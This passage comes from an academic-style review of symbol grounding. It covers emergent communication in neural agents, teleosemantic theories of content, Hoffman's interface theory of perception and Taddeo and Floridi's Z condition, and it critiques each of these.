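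The noise test does not rule out a connection between the symbols and kinds of thing. Networks trained on the harder game succeeded 83 per cent of the time with different photographs, so they must have used some property that photographs of the same kind tend to share. But only 19 of the 100 runs of that game succeeded at all.

### Why telling things apart leaves words so free

Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues (2024), in *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication*, proved that agents can play a discrimination game as well as possible with messages that group things arbitrarily. They call a set of messages semantically consistent if two things with the same message are, on average, more alike than two things chosen at random. When the receiver chooses between two candidates drawn independently, the best sender minimises

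Σ *P*(*m*)²

where *P*(*m*) is how often the sender uses the message *m*. The formula depends on how evenly the sender uses its messages, but not on which things share a message.

Suppose there are two words for four mushrooms, which have hues of 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9. One language groups 0.1 with 0.2 and 0.8 with 0.9, while another groups 0.1 with 0.9 and 0.2 with 0.8. Both languages separate four of the six possible pairs, so they lead to equal success if all pairs are equally common.

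Now suppose the receiver has to estimate the hue instead of choosing between two mushrooms, and its loss is the square of its error. Its best response to a word is the average hue of the mushrooms that word describes. The average loss is 0.0025 with the first language and 0.125 with the second, so the second language is no better than having no words. Ben Zion and colleagues prove that the best languages for this task, which they call reconstruction, are semantically consistent as long as a consistent language is possible. Rewarding near misses has the same effect here as in Jäger's signalling games.

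Both proofs assume that the receiver can learn any rule, which real networks can't. In experiments with images of coloured shapes, networks trained to discriminate did give the same message to somewhat similar images. The variation among images with the same message was 18 per cent lower than after a random reshuffle, compared with 48 per cent lower for networks trained on reconstruction. The discriminating networks communicated better even though their messages had less coherent meanings. They picked the target out of 41 images 62 per cent of the time, against 32 per cent for the reconstruction networks.

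The choice of alternatives also mattered. In a version with handwritten digits, the messages corresponded to digits much more closely when the experimenters always showed the target alongside images of other digits than when they chose the alternatives at random. Showing other digits makes the context more informative, but the experimenters had to know the digit categories to do it.

### Words that come from a teacher

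Another way to restrict what words can mean is to teach them. Vera (2026), in *Lexical Consensus*, gave agents nonsense words from Lewis Carroll, such as "slithy" and "vorpal", and a few example images for each. All the agents used the same vision network, which stayed fixed. In the simplest version, an agent averages the network's outputs for each word's examples, then gives a new image the word with the closest average. With five examples of each word, one agent named 59 of 60 new images correctly.

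Vera then taught words for pairs of categories to test whether agents could learn any grouping equally well. The agents chose among three words, so guessing would be correct about 33 per cent of the time.

| What each word covers | Correct names |
|---|---|
| One category | 94% |
| Two categories that look similar | 85% |
| Two that look moderately different | 65% |
| Two that look very different | 53% |

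Vera calls this a gradient of perceptual coherence and describes the last group as approaching chance, though 53 per cent is well above it. In a further experiment with 100 pairs of categories, accuracy depended on how similar the categories looked to the network, and similarity in meaning had almost no further effect. This is a problem for goal-relevant categories, which may have to group things that look different, such as unripe and rotten fruit. The simple learners in this study would struggle to learn a word for "to be left", even if it was useful.

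Vera also tested whether agents that had learned from different examples came to agree. They were unanimous on 98 per cent of images with feedback about the group's choices, and on 93 per cent without it. Sharing a perceptual system had not been enough to align Steels and Belpaeme's solitary learners, but those agents had to invent their own categories, whereas Vera's learned a fixed list from a teacher. Vera acknowledges that agreement without feedback was too high for the experiment to show much about what feedback adds.

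Reaching agreement also did not make the agents' internal representations noticeably more alike. When Vera let each agent adjust a layer between its vision network and its words, random feedback made the agents' representations more similar than feedback from the group did. Ohmer and colleagues' agents did change how they represented objects, but their visual networks could learn during the game.

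When Vera replaced the network's output with random vectors, naming accuracy fell to 30 per cent, about the level of guessing. Bouchacourt and Baroni found the opposite effect with random inputs. An agent that can compare two patches of noise still cannot learn from a few of them what the next member of the category will look like. Naming a new object on its own is therefore a stricter test of a shared category than choosing between two objects in view.

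### Making success harder to achieve by accident

A successful game shows that the speaker's way of choosing words and the hearer's way of responding fit together in that context, but it doesn't determine either one separately. Rewards correct only the differences in meaning that lead to failure, so even agents with a great deal at stake may never resolve the others.

Suppose two foragers use "ba" successfully in a wood where the yellow mushrooms are also the small ones. One may mean "yellow" and the other "small". To find out, an experimenter could plant large yellow mushrooms and small red ones, which would vary the context as the bright blue object does. The experimenter could also bring in foragers from elsewhere and let every forager talk to every other, which would reveal codes that work only between particular partners. Finally, the experimenter could change the task so that a hearer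 had to sort mushrooms one at a time or choose how long to soak them. A word that meant only "the yellower of these two" would be of little use for those tasks.

If the foragers passed all these tests, it would be reasonable to say that they shared a category. But their agreement would not show whether they were all using "ba" for yellow mushrooms, for edible ones, or for the act of eating, because the same question arises for a forager that has never talked to anyone.

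## What a payoff-driven category is about

In Cangelosi and Harnad's world of toil and theft, a forager calls EAT when it is about to eat, and it should eat every mushroom with black spots and no others. An observer could translate the call as "edible", "black-spotted" or "eat this". The payoffs don't favour any of these translations, because a forager that ate all the edible mushrooms would eat the same ones as a forager that ate all the spotted ones, and so earn the same points. A hearer that simply obeyed accurate calls would do equally well.

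Spots and edibility can occur separately, unlike Quine's rabbits and undetached rabbit parts. An experimenter could add a poisonous mushroom with black spots. The forager would presumably call EAT and eat the mushroom, which would show that the forager responds to spots. But this would not show whether the call was false, because the call would be true if EAT means "black-spotted" and false if it means "edible".

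### Flies and pellets

Philosophers usually discuss this problem with the example of a frog that darts its tongue at small, dark, moving things. In a pond these are mostly flies, but the frog will also snap at a pellet that someone flicks past it. The same state of its visual system triggers the tongue in both cases. The frog is wrong about the pellet if that state means "food", but right if it means "small, dark, moving thing", even though the pellet isn't food.

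The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) explains that if a state represented whatever causes it, as the simplest theory of content holds, nobody could ever be wrong. Suppose Joan sees a small fox and believes it is a cat. Since foxes can also cause this belief, its content would have to be "a cat or a small fox", and Joan would be right.

*Teleosemantics* is a family of theories that try to allow for error by appealing to functions. On the usual version, a thing's function is what it, or things of its type, were selected for. A damaged gland can have the function of secreting a hormone it no longer secretes. Likewise, a state can have the function of responding to food and fail to perform it when a pellet goes by. Some of these theories count learning as a form of selection, so they could apply both to foragers that evolve their connection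 weights and to those that learn them.

According to PhilPapers' *Teleological Accounts of Mental Content*, the main objection to these accounts is that functions are indeterminate. Fred Dretske illustrated this with ocean bacteria containing tiny magnets that steer them towards magnetic north, and so down into the oxygen-free sediment they need. Someone holding a bar magnet nearby can lead them up to their deaths. The magnets have then misled the bacteria if their function is to indicate oxygen-free sediment, but are working perfectly if it is to indicate the local direction of magnetic north. Selection favoured the magnets because they indicated sediment by indicating north, so it does not obviously favour either description.

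Dretske answered in 1986 that a creature must be able to learn new ways of detecting the same thing. Suppose a forager first recognises edible mushrooms by their spots, then by their smell, and can go on adding cues indefinitely. Its category would then match edibility rather than any fixed list of cues. Philosophers dispute whether this solves the problem, and the requirement seems to imply that inborn senses cannot misrepresent. Dretske later seems to have dropped it as a general condition. Cangelosi and Harnad's foragers would not meet the requirement anyway, because spots are the only sign of edibility in their world.

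### Food or spots

The philosopher Ruth Millikan considers how creatures use a state as well as what causes it. On her theory, every representation passes from a producer to a consumer. In the frog, the producer is the visual system and the consumer is the mechanism that catches prey. A state means whatever had to be true of the world at the time for the consumer to do its job in the way that led to its selection. The prey-catching mechanism's job is to feed the frog, and it fed past frogs only when food was there. The frog's state therefore means "frog food here, now", and a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake.

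The same method applies to signals between animals. *Teleosemantics* (2016) uses it for monkeys' alarm calls, where the hearers' behaviour determines when a call is true. When a beaver splashes its tail on the water, other beavers dive for cover. Diving helps them only if there is danger, so the splash means "danger here, now". By this reasoning, EAT would mean "edible", because eating in response to the call benefits a hearer only if the mushroom is worth eating.

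A signal can have this kind of content even if it is usually false. Suppose that diving lowers a beaver's payoff by 1 unit but prevents a loss of 10 when the danger is real. Beavers should splash whenever the chance of danger is above one in ten, although at that threshold nine splashes in ten would be false alarms. Payoffs therefore affect how often a signal is false as well as what it means.

One objection is that Millikan's method includes too much in the content. Frogs also needed oxygen to benefit from flies, but the frog's state does not seem to be about oxygen. Millikan's defenders can answer that only conditions specific to the state count, and oxygen is there whether or not the state occurs. The philosopher Karen Neander raises a harder case. An infected fly or a nearby crow could also have prevented a frog from benefiting, so the content would then seem to be "uninfected food with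 no crow nearby". Millikan replies that the visual system could have the function of tracking such a complex condition only if it were sensitive to something that carried the information, and no such information reaches the frog's eye.

This reply seems reasonable, but it makes content depend partly on what the producer can detect. A critic could then ask why the content should include nutrition, which the frog's eye detects only through size, darkness and movement.

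Neander's own theory starts from the producer. Collier's *Seeing Past Causes* explains that, for Neander (2017), a non-conceptual state has the content F if and only if it has the function of being caused by F. A fly's size, darkness and movement set off the frog's state, but the fly's nutritional value does not, so on this view the frog sees the pellet correctly. EAT would mean "black-spotted", since the spots cause the call. Collier contrasts this with a version in which the state has the function of *covarying* with F, or tending to occur together with it. That version could still allow EAT to mean "edible", because a call can covary with edibility without being caused by it.

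Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu supports Neander's side. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that occurs when they see red. The mutants enjoy this state, so every morning they climb a hill to look at the sunrise or red flowers. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and selection favours the mutation for that reason alone. Pietroski thinks the state means "red". Millikan's method seems to make it about the absence of snorf, even if no kimu could recognise a snorf.

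The corresponding objection to Neander is that a frog could starve on a diet of pellets without ever misperceiving anything. Neander's defenders can reply that the frog's eyesight is working even though its feeding has failed, and that it would misperceive if damage to its visual system made it respond to something large and pale. The distinction matters for whether payoffs give categories their meaning, because on Neander's theory payoffs help explain why the frog has the state, but the state is not about nourishment.

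The two theories are harder to tell apart for the simulated foragers. A fly has nutrients as well as an appearance, while a simulated mushroom has only a list of features. The program counts eating it as correct because it has black spots, and the story about toxins and regrowth exists only in the experimenters' description. In that world, "edible" can therefore refer only to the spots or to the program's rule about them.

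It may also be a mistake to expect a single answer for such a simple agent. Kingsbury considers indeterminacy a fault in a theory of states that belong to complex representational systems. A forager with three calls hardly has such a system, so perhaps no translation of EAT is better than the others.

### Describing and directing

The third translation, "eat this", is an instruction instead of a description. Millikan argues that some simple representations are both, and calls them "pushmi-pullyu" representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. A single state in the frog would mean something like "food there" and "snap at it". EAT fits this pattern well. The same output goes with a kind of mushroom and with the action of eating it, and the foragers are never too full to eat, so they never identify that kind of mushroom without eating it.

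The descriptive half adds something even if the state always leads to the same action, because the two halves can fail separately. If a forager calls EAT over a poisonous mushroom and the hearer eats it, the hearer has followed the instruction but the description is false. If the mushroom is edible and the hearer walks past, the description is true but the hearer has not followed the instruction.

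The thieves in Cangelosi and Harnad's simulation used EAT together with MARK to decide when to return to a mushroom, which is some evidence that EAT can do more than trigger eating. A clearer test would give the foragers varying needs. If a hungry forager ate on hearing EAT, while a full one stored the mushroom or led its young to it, the call would work more like a description that hearers could use for different purposes.

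### Explaining success

The philosopher Nicholas Shea bases content on the tasks a system performs. He counts an outcome as a task if the system reaches it reliably from different starting points and in different conditions, and if evolution, learning or the outcome's contribution to the system's survival has helped to stabilise it. He then asks which relations between the system's internal states and the world explain its success.

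A frog's state correlates with many things, including a pattern of light on its retina, a small dark thing in front of it, and food. Shea favours the correlation that explains success most directly. The pattern of light helps the frog to feed only because it correlates with a small dark thing, and catching a small dark thing helps only because such things are usually food. The correlation with food explains the frog's success most directly, so on this account, as on Millikan's, the frog is wrong about the pellet.

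But the most direct explanation depends on what needs explaining. The size and position of the target are enough to explain how the frog aims its tongue, but an explanation of how it stays alive has to mention food. A defender of Shea's approach can reply that the task comes first, and that selection stabilised feeding. This narrows the choice, but one can describe a task in more or less detail, so some indeterminacy probably remains. In the foragers' case, "eating edible mushrooms" and "eating spotted mushrooms" describe the same successes.

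### Does selection hide the world?

Teleosemantics assumes that there are flies, mushrooms and spots for categories to be about. The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman doubts that perception gives access to such things. His "interface theory" compares perception to a computer desktop, where a blue, rectangular icon is useful although nothing inside the machine is blue and rectangular. On this theory, evolution selects for perceptions that guide behaviour well, and these need not resemble the world at all.

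Mark, Marion and Hoffman (2010), in *Natural selection and veridical perceptions*, tested the idea with evolutionary games. In the simplest, two agents take turns to choose among three territories, each with between 1 and 100 units of food. An agent with the "truth" strategy sees the exact amounts. An agent with the "simple" strategy sees only green for amounts above a boundary and red for the rest, and picks a green territory at random if there is one. Because it takes in less information, it chooses first. Its average payoff is

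(*b* + 1)/2 + (*m*/2)(1 − (*b*/*m*)³)

where *b* is the boundary and *m* is the largest possible amount. The best boundary is *m*/√3, or about 58 out of 100, which gives an average of 69.7 units. Choosing blindly would give 50.5, and always getting the best of the three territories would give 75.5. Two categories are therefore enough for about three-quarters of the possible improvement.

The truth strategy takes in about 20 bits of information about the three territories, and the simple strategy takes in 3. When Mark and colleagues reduced an agent's payoff for each bit it took in, the simple strategy drove the truth strategy to extinction for most category boundaries, unless the reduction was very small.

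The simple strategy still preserves the order of amounts, because green always means more food than red. Mark and colleagues therefore tested an agent that did not have to preserve this order. They changed the payoff so that a medium amount of a resource was best, and too much was as bad as too little. A "critical realist" agent had three categories, each covering one continuous range of amounts. An "interface" agent also had three, but it could group very small and very large amounts together. The category "to be left" similarly grouped two extremes, unripe and rotten fruit.

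When there was no payoff penalty for information, truth agents did best. Against critical realists, they averaged 65.7 units, compared with 63.2 for interface agents and 60.2 for other critical realists. Interface agents took over once the penalty for truth exceeded about 4.3 per cent of the truth agents' average payoff. That threshold was only 2.8 per cent with 30 territories, and 0.5 per cent with 30 resources in each of three territories. Critical realists died out whenever the starting population included interface agents.

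The truth agents lost only when perceiving took too much effort, so their defeat shows that detail takes effort, as in the soaking example. The critical realists' defeat is better evidence for Hoffman's view. In the basic game they had as many categories as the interface agents and perceiving took them the same effort, but they lost because they could not group amounts by payoff. Mark and colleagues conclude that selection *can* drive true perceptions to extinction, not that it always does.

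### Fitness against truth

Prakash, Stephens and colleagues make a stronger claim in a later theorem, presented in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, which compares two strategies for choosing between percepts. The "truth" strategy finds the most probable state of the world behind each percept, then chooses the percept whose state has the highest payoff. The "fitness-only" strategy averages the payoff over all the states that could lie behind each percept.

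Their example has two percepts and three foods, worth 20, 4 and 3 units. The 20-unit food is rare. The table shows the probability of each food given each percept, calculated from their figures using Bayes' rule.

| Percept | Food worth 20 | Food worth 4 | Food worth 3 | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/13 | 9/13 | 3/13 | 5.0 |
| Second | 3/15 | 3/15 | 9/15 | 6.6 |

The truth strategy takes the first percept to be the food worth 4 and the second to be the food worth 3, so it chooses the first. The fitness-only strategy chooses the second and gains 1.6 units more on average. Prakash and colleagues prove that, across all possible payoffs and prior probabilities, the chance that fitness-only drives truth to extinction is at least

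(*n* − 3)/(*n* − 1)

where *n* is the number of percepts. This is 78 per cent for 10 percepts and 98 per cent for 100.

The theorem supports less than its title suggests. Both strategies use the same percepts, so it compares two ways of making decisions, not two ways of dividing up the world. The truth strategy also discards most of what the agent knows, including the one-in-five chance that the second percept comes from the richest food. An agent that cared about truth could keep all the probabilities and multiply them by the payoffs, as the fitness-only strategy does. That strategy depends on accurate probabilities about the world, so its success is weak evidence that perception has nothing to do with the world.

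O'Connor identifies another gap in the argument. Even if payoffs determine categories, concluding that categories fail to track the world requires assuming that payoffs have little to do with how the world is structured. O'Connor considers this assumption unwarranted, since very similar situations usually call for the same action. Prakash and colleagues do rely on a similar assumption, because their proof allows payoffs to be almost arbitrary, with sudden jumps between neighbouring states.

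O'Connor's reply is less effective against the games of Mark and colleagues, where payoffs changed smoothly and interface agents still beat critical realists. But those interface agents still grouped neighbouring amounts together almost everywhere, and mainly lost the difference between too little and too much. Edelman accepts that percepts need not resemble objects, but argues that perception can still be truthful about relations. The interface agents preserved some relations between amounts and lost others.

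Many animals would have a serious problem if they couldn't tell too little from too much. Dalla Riva's *Between Interface and Truth* attributes this point to Barton Anderson, who made it in 2015. An animal that perceives only that its level of some resource is wrong doesn't know whether to look for more or avoid it. The agents in the games never face this problem, because they only choose a territory and collect what is there.

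### What a second goal adds

An animal with several goals may need distinctions that no single goal requires. Suppose a forager finds mushrooms between one and six days old. Young ones are toxic and old ones are rotten, so it should eat only those that are three or four days old. The oldest are also dry enough to burn, and the forager sometimes needs to light a fire.

| Age in days | When hungry | When lighting a fire | Category for eating alone | Category for both goals |
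|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leave | Leave | A | A |
| 2 | Leave | Leave | A | A |
| 3 | Eat | Leave | B | B |
| 4 | Eat | Leave | B | B |
| 5 | Leave | Burn | A | C |
| 6 | Leave | Burn | A | C |

A forager that only eats needs two categories of mushroom, one of which groups the youngest with the oldest. If it also lights fires, it needs three, each covering a continuous period of a mushroom's life. These three categories follow the order in which mushrooms age, even though the forager was never rewarded for knowing their age.

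A second goal has this effect only if it treats the two ends of the scale differently. If the forager used mushrooms from days 2 and 5 as bait instead of lighting fires, it would again need three categories: days 1 and 6, days 2 and 5, and days 3 and 4. These are finer than before, but two of them still combine young mushrooms with old ones.

Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, tested the effect of additional goals by adapting the simulations behind Hoffman's theory. Their agents chose among resources numbered 1 to 11 and saw each as either red or green. Berke and colleagues called a perceptual system veridical if it showed all the numbers below some boundary in one colour and all those above it in the other. Only about 1 per cent of possible systems meet this definition. Each simulation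 had 1,000 agents, and the simulations that varied the number of goals ran for 1,500 generations. An agent always knew its current goal and could adapt its choices to that goal, but it could not change which resources looked red.

With one goal, veridical systems became the most common type in 8 per cent of simulations. This rose to 12 per cent with five goals, more than half with 200, and 97 per cent with 2,000. How much the goals differed also mattered. In a second set of simulations, with only two goals and 500 generations, veridical systems won every time when the payoffs overlapped by about a tenth, and in 91 per cent of simulations when they overlapped by about half. When the payoffs were almost identical, interface systems won in 90 per cent.

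These results strongly answer arguments based on a single payoff, but the agents' perception was "veridical" only in a modest sense. With 2,000 goals, most agents split the scale near the middle, so they saw only whether a number was low or high. The simulations also assume that similar resources have similar payoffs, as O'Connor expects. If payoffs varied at random, Berke and colleagues would expect no kind of perceptual system to have an advantage.

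The argument also requires perception to stay the same when goals change. Berke and colleagues point to visual illusions in which two equal lines still look unequal after someone has measured them, but they acknowledge that psychologists disagree about how generally this holds. If hunger and cold could each change how mushrooms looked, the forager could use one set of categories for eating and another for lighting fires. An agent with more perceptual dimensions than goals could also reserve a dimension for each goal. Berke and colleagues allow that the interface theory may suit a dung beetle, which perhaps has only one use for its ball of dung.

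The designer of an artificial agent can decide whether its goals share a perceptual system. Cangelosi and Harnad's foragers used the same hidden units for eating and marking, and those two goals were enough for the units to separate spots from stalk colour.

Dalla Riva proves a general result for perception that stays fixed across goals. For two states of the world, *w*₁ and *w*₂, the need to tell them apart is

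σ²(*w*₁, *w*₂) = average over goals of (*f*(*w*₁) − *f*(*w*₂))²

where *f* gives the value of each state for a particular goal. If this is zero, the agent loses nothing by putting the two states in one category. If it is above zero, the best perceptual system separates them, provided that it has enough categories. Suppose a mushroom is worth 1 when it suits the forager's current goal and 0 otherwise, and that the forager is hungry half the time and lighting fires the other half. The figure for mushrooms aged one and six days is then 0.5. For mushrooms aged one and two days it is 0, so the forager has no reason to distinguish them. New goals can add necessary distinctions but never remove any. When categories are scarce, the ones that matter most often, or matter most to fitness, take priority.

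Dalla Riva calls the result "ecological veridicality", a more limited realism than the claim that perception shows the world as it is. The result leaves part of the question about EAT open. If foragers used spotted mushrooms for food, bait and trade, "eat this" would no longer be a good translation, because the call would not be tied to a single action. But σ² compares states of the world, not the properties they share. So as long as all and only the spotted mushrooms are edible, additional goals can give a forager reasons to distinguish one mushroom from another, but they cannot show whether the forager's category is about the spots or the food.

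## Whether goals set by a designer can ground a symbol

Whether EAT means "edible", "black-spotted" or "eat this", it has that meaning because of payoffs that Cangelosi and Harnad chose. They rewarded the foragers for eating spotted mushrooms, and could as easily have rewarded them for eating plain ones. If the call means anything, perhaps it means only what the experimenters put there. As an argument, the objection runs:

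1. An agent can use a symbol rightly or wrongly only if it has goals.
2. An artificial agent gets its goals from its designer.
3. If an agent's goals come from outside, so does any meaning that depends on them.
4. A symbol whose meaning comes from outside the agent is not grounded.
5. The symbols of artificial agents are therefore not grounded.

Anyone who thinks that a machine's symbols could be grounded has to reject one of the first four claims. Taddeo and Floridi try to ground symbols without goals. Others accept that goals are necessary but deny that their origin matters.

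### The Z condition and eight proposals

Taddeo and Floridi (2005), in *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem*, argue that any solution must meet the Z condition. A designer may not install semantic resources in the agent beforehand, and nobody who already has a semantics may supply them later. The agent may have its own sensors, motors, memory, algorithms and other resources, as long as these are not already semantic.

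Taddeo and Floridi (2005) tested proposals by Harnad, Mayo, Sun, Davidsson, Vogt, Rosenstein and Cohen, Billard and Dautenhahn, and Varshavskaya against the "zero semantical commitment condition", which forbids semantic resources that are innate or supplied from outside the agent. They found that all eight failed.

| Proposal | Where symbols get their meaning | Why it fails the test |
|---|---|---|
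| Harnad | Features that a network finds in sensory patterns | A trainer corrects the network, or someone builds in biases and checks the results |
| Mayo | Sets of percepts formed for a task | The agent needs the task's criteria first |
| Sun | Trial and error in pursuit of goals | The programmer sets the goals and rewards |
| Davidsson | Descriptions learned from observation and examples | A person selects the descriptions or classifies the examples |
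| Vogt | Guessing games between robots | The games assume that the symbols already have meaning |
| Rosenstein and Cohen | Predictions from how distances change over time | The programmer supplies the coordinate system that organises the data |
| Billard and Dautenhahn | Imitation of a teacher | The teacher knows the vocabulary from the start |
| Varshavskaya | Requests that serve a robot's drives | The robot has a built-in protolanguage and a human trainer |

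Some of these verdicts are easy to accept. In Billard and Dautenhahn's simulation, eight agents learned words from a ninth that already knew them all, so the simulation doesn't show how the ninth could have learned them.

Taddeo and Floridi's verdict on Harnad is less convincing. They argue that even a network without a trainer needs built-in biases, and that a person still has to check whether the groups it finds make sense. But the network finds the same groups whether or not anyone checks them, so the check affects only the researchers' confidence. Every learner also has to favour some features over others, and if any such preference counts as semantic, then a newborn child fails Taddeo and Floridi's test too.

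### Categories made for a task

Mayo's 2003 proposal is the closest of the eight to a goal-relevant partition. An agent could divide its sensory data in countless ways, and Mayo argues that it could never find the best division without a bias, which a task provides. The agent groups percepts by their practical use and learns the symbols that most help it perform the task. The same symbol can appear in the symbol sets for several tasks, and Mayo uses this overlap to explain abstract words. "Victory", for example, gets its general meaning from what victories in chess, tennis, war and love have in common.

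Taddeo and Floridi reply that the agent must already have the criteria for the task, which are a semantic resource it did not develop itself. They make the same complaint about CLARION, Sun's program, which learns from rewards and punishments. The programmer decides what counts as success, so "the semantical commitment could not be more explicit". They also don't think letting the agents evolve would help, because the programmer would still choose the environment and the fitness formula, which determines which agents reproduce.

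This criticism applies to every forager in Cangelosi's simulations, but the programmer did not supply the same thing in all of them. In the toil-and-theft simulation, the program's corrections supplied the categories themselves. The 1998 program supplied only payoffs, without labels or a description of the task, and the foragers' networks did not even have an input for their energy.

Cangelosi and Parisi knew which two classes the foragers should find, because they had designed the mushrooms. But a designer can set a goal without supplying the categories, or even knowing them. Suppose engineers send a robot to a distant planet and reward it for using little power. It might learn to distinguish two kinds of ground that look the same to the engineers and that they have no words for.

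A designer can therefore set an agent's goals without necessarily supplying the meaning of its symbols. A critic could fairly reply that the designer still supplies the standard, and that without it the agent's categories would be neither right nor wrong. This narrows the dispute to whether the standard has to originate in the agent.

### A robot that needs no goals

Taddeo and Floridi (2007) propose their own solution, action-based semantics, in *A Praxical Solution of the Symbol Grounding Problem*. At first, the meaning of an agent's symbol is an internal state of the agent, and each such state corresponds to an action the agent performs. Their example is FOTOC, a robot that moves around a laboratory and has light sensors on its sides.

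The robot consists of two machines. Machine 1 deals with the environment, and each interaction *e* puts it into a state

*S* = *f*(*e*)

Machine 2 deals only with the states of Machine 1. It registers each state more coarsely than Machine 1 does, takes an unused symbol from a store, and records the state and the symbol as a pair. The symbol is therefore

*g*(*f*(*e*))

If Machine 2 later receives a state that it can't distinguish from one in its memory, it uses the same symbol again. With "ba" and "bo" as the symbols, the result might look like this:

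| What the robot does | State of Machine 1 | What Machine 2 registers | Symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns left by 15° | Left | Turning | ba |
| Turns left by 30° | Left | Turning | ba |
| Turns right by 30° | Right | Turning | ba |
| Goes straight on | Straight | Straight | bo |

"Ba" covers both left and right turns because Machine 2 is too coarse to distinguish them. No part of the robot has to judge that the turns are alike, and the robot gains nothing by grouping them. Its purpose doesn't matter either, since a left turn gives "ba" the same meaning whether the robot turned to avoid an obstacle, at random or by mistake. Taddeo and Floridi conclude that the process satisfies the Z condition. They point out that sunflowers follow the sun without any semantic resources, so even goal-directed behaviour doesn't have to presuppose meaning.

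Müller uses the sunflower example to argue against Taddeo and Floridi. If the robot has no goals, it isn't trying to do anything, and no pairing of a symbol with a state is better than any other. It is then hard to see why the robot's states should have meaning when a sunflower's do not. If the robot is an agent that succeeds in linking symbols to actions, it has goals, but Taddeo and Floridi rejected other proposals for relying on a standard of success.

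The theory also seems to imply that no symbol can be false. Suppose the robot's wheels spin on a polished floor, so that Machine 1 enters its "left" state although the robot has not turned. Machine 2 then produces "ba", which means the state that Machine 1 is in. The symbol is wrong only if it was supposed to indicate a real turn, and a theory without purposes can't explain what a symbol is supposed to indicate. The purpose of the symbols is also unclear. The higher level can affect the lower one in this kind of design, but the theory does not specify what the robot could do with "ba" that it could not do without it.

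Nothing in a single robot determines how coarse Machine 2's categories should be, either. Taddeo and Floridi acknowledge that "turning left" could give way to "turning", and "turning" to "moving", until the robot had only the vaguest meanings. They rely on a population of robots to prevent this. Some robots have one symbol for three kinds of predator, while others have a symbol for each. The robots play guessing games about hiding and feeding, and those that respond to a symbol with the right action are more likely to survive. Over generations, the population should settle on a useful balance between general and specific symbols.

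Payoffs therefore come back into the account, although Taddeo and Floridi insist that the symbols already had their meanings before the agents began to communicate. Payoffs also help to explain how an agent learns to use its symbols consistently. The agent follows Hebb's rule, by which connections between units that are active together grow stronger, so a pairing it has often used becomes stable. Taddeo and Floridi suppose that agents would follow this rule because some parts of the environment provide more energy to those that do. No program ranks the whole population, so they think that nothing outside the agents and their surroundings guides the process. But in a simulation, somebody has to decide where the energy goes, and Taddeo and Floridi had objected to Sun's evolving agents partly because the programmer chose the environment.

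Action-based semantics was meant to show that symbols can have meaning without goals. Its difficulties support the opposite view, that an agent can use a symbol wrongly only if it has some goal or function.

### Goals that evolution supplied

Animals did not choose their goals either. A frog's hunger and its means of satisfying it both came from evolution. If goals that came from outside an agent prevented its symbols from being grounded, no animal, including humans, could have grounded symbols.

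Müller uses this point to argue that nothing can meet the Z condition. Animals that need food and shelter might come to use symbols for things they care about, but this would take many generations, each born with goals it had not acquired for itself. The Z condition therefore seems to exclude a plausible account of how a species came to have meaning.

Unlike evolution, the designer of a mushroom sorter has a meaning in mind, "edible", but that meaning need not reach the agent. If the programmer of the 1998 simulation had believed it was about moths and flowers, the same payoffs would still have produced the same foragers, because selection in the program, like natural selection, works on payoffs, however the programmer interprets them. When a trainer corrects an agent with labels, however, the trainer's own categories do affect what the agent learns.

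Taddeo and Floridi allow that engineers might build an agent whose symbols are "semantically grounded somehow", but they ask how an agent could ground its symbols autonomously. Understood as a rule for explanations, the Z condition is reasonable, because an account of how meaning first arises should not assume that meaning already exists. But an agent may have meaningful symbols even if its history does not explain the origin of meaning.

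Taddeo and Floridi discuss Kismet, a robotic head that learned "green" when a trainer showed it a green object and said the word. They object that the trainer supplied the link between the word and the colour. But a child learning "green" gets the same help, and also has an inborn capacity for language. They accept these advantages in people, and nobody concludes that the word means nothing to the child. Taddeo and Floridi also suspect that Kismet would use "green" only for the object it had seen, as "Blackie" might name one black dog. If so, that is a better reason to doubt that Kismet has the concept, and it doesn't depend on who taught Kismet the word.

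The objection that a machine's goals come "from outside" is therefore ambiguous. It can mean that the goals originated with the designer or that they still belong to the designer. A goal's origin alone does not show that it belongs to someone else, since a frog's hunger originated outside the frog but is still the frog's own. Anyone making the objection needs another reason to think that a machine's goals remain the designer's. One possible reason is that most machines, unlike frogs, do not have to achieve their goals to keep existing.

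Müller's claim that goals are necessary but not sufficient for meaning also counts against the objection. If protozoa can have goals without meaning, then a designer who gives a robot a goal has not yet given it meaning. The goal would be one of the resources that the Z condition allows an agent to have. Müller nevertheless agrees with Taddeo and Floridi that a proposal breaks the condition once it treats one result as better than another. That position is hard to reconcile with the claim about goals, which seems better supported.

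### Success for whom?

Steels announced his conclusion in the title of his 2008 paper, "The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?" Müller reports that Steels thought almost 25 years of philosophical discussion had achieved little, and recast Searle's challenge as a question for engineers. Steels asked whether one can build a system with a body, sensors and motors that recognises patterns, stores links between objects, symbols and concepts, and uses all of this to communicate about the world. He answered yes because he had robots that did so.

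Müller objects that Searle had asked something else, and that such a robot is still the kind of symbol-manipulating device that Searle was attacking.

Taddeo and Floridi criticise the guessing game, which Vogt used with robots. They compare it to giving a Chinese–Chinese dictionary to several people who know no Chinese, and expecting them to succeed because there are more of them. The comparison is unfair in one respect, since the robots have percepts as well as words, but it is a good reply to the view that agreement alone could give words their meaning. Vogt had said that he was simply assuming that the robots' symbols were meaningful to them.

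Müller's question about communicative success was "'success' to whom?" The answer depends on whether he means the share of games that succeed or the success of a single game. Only the experimenters calculate the share, and the agents never receive it. But the agents adjust their links between words and categories after each game, so the success of a single game does have a role inside them.

That role still seems arbitrary for the agents. If the programmer reversed the rule, so that agents strengthened the links that had failed and weakened those that had worked, they would communicate badly. But they would follow the new rule just as they had followed the old one, and nothing else would go wrong for them.

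### The easy problem and the hard one

Müller bases his easy and hard grounding problems on the philosopher David Chalmers's distinction between two problems of consciousness. Chalmers's easy problem is to explain abilities such as discriminating between things and reporting one's mental states, and his hard problem is to explain why any experience accompanies them. Müller's easy problem is likewise about function, while his hard one involves the experience of understanding. He adds that his hard problem may be badly formed if Chalmers's is.

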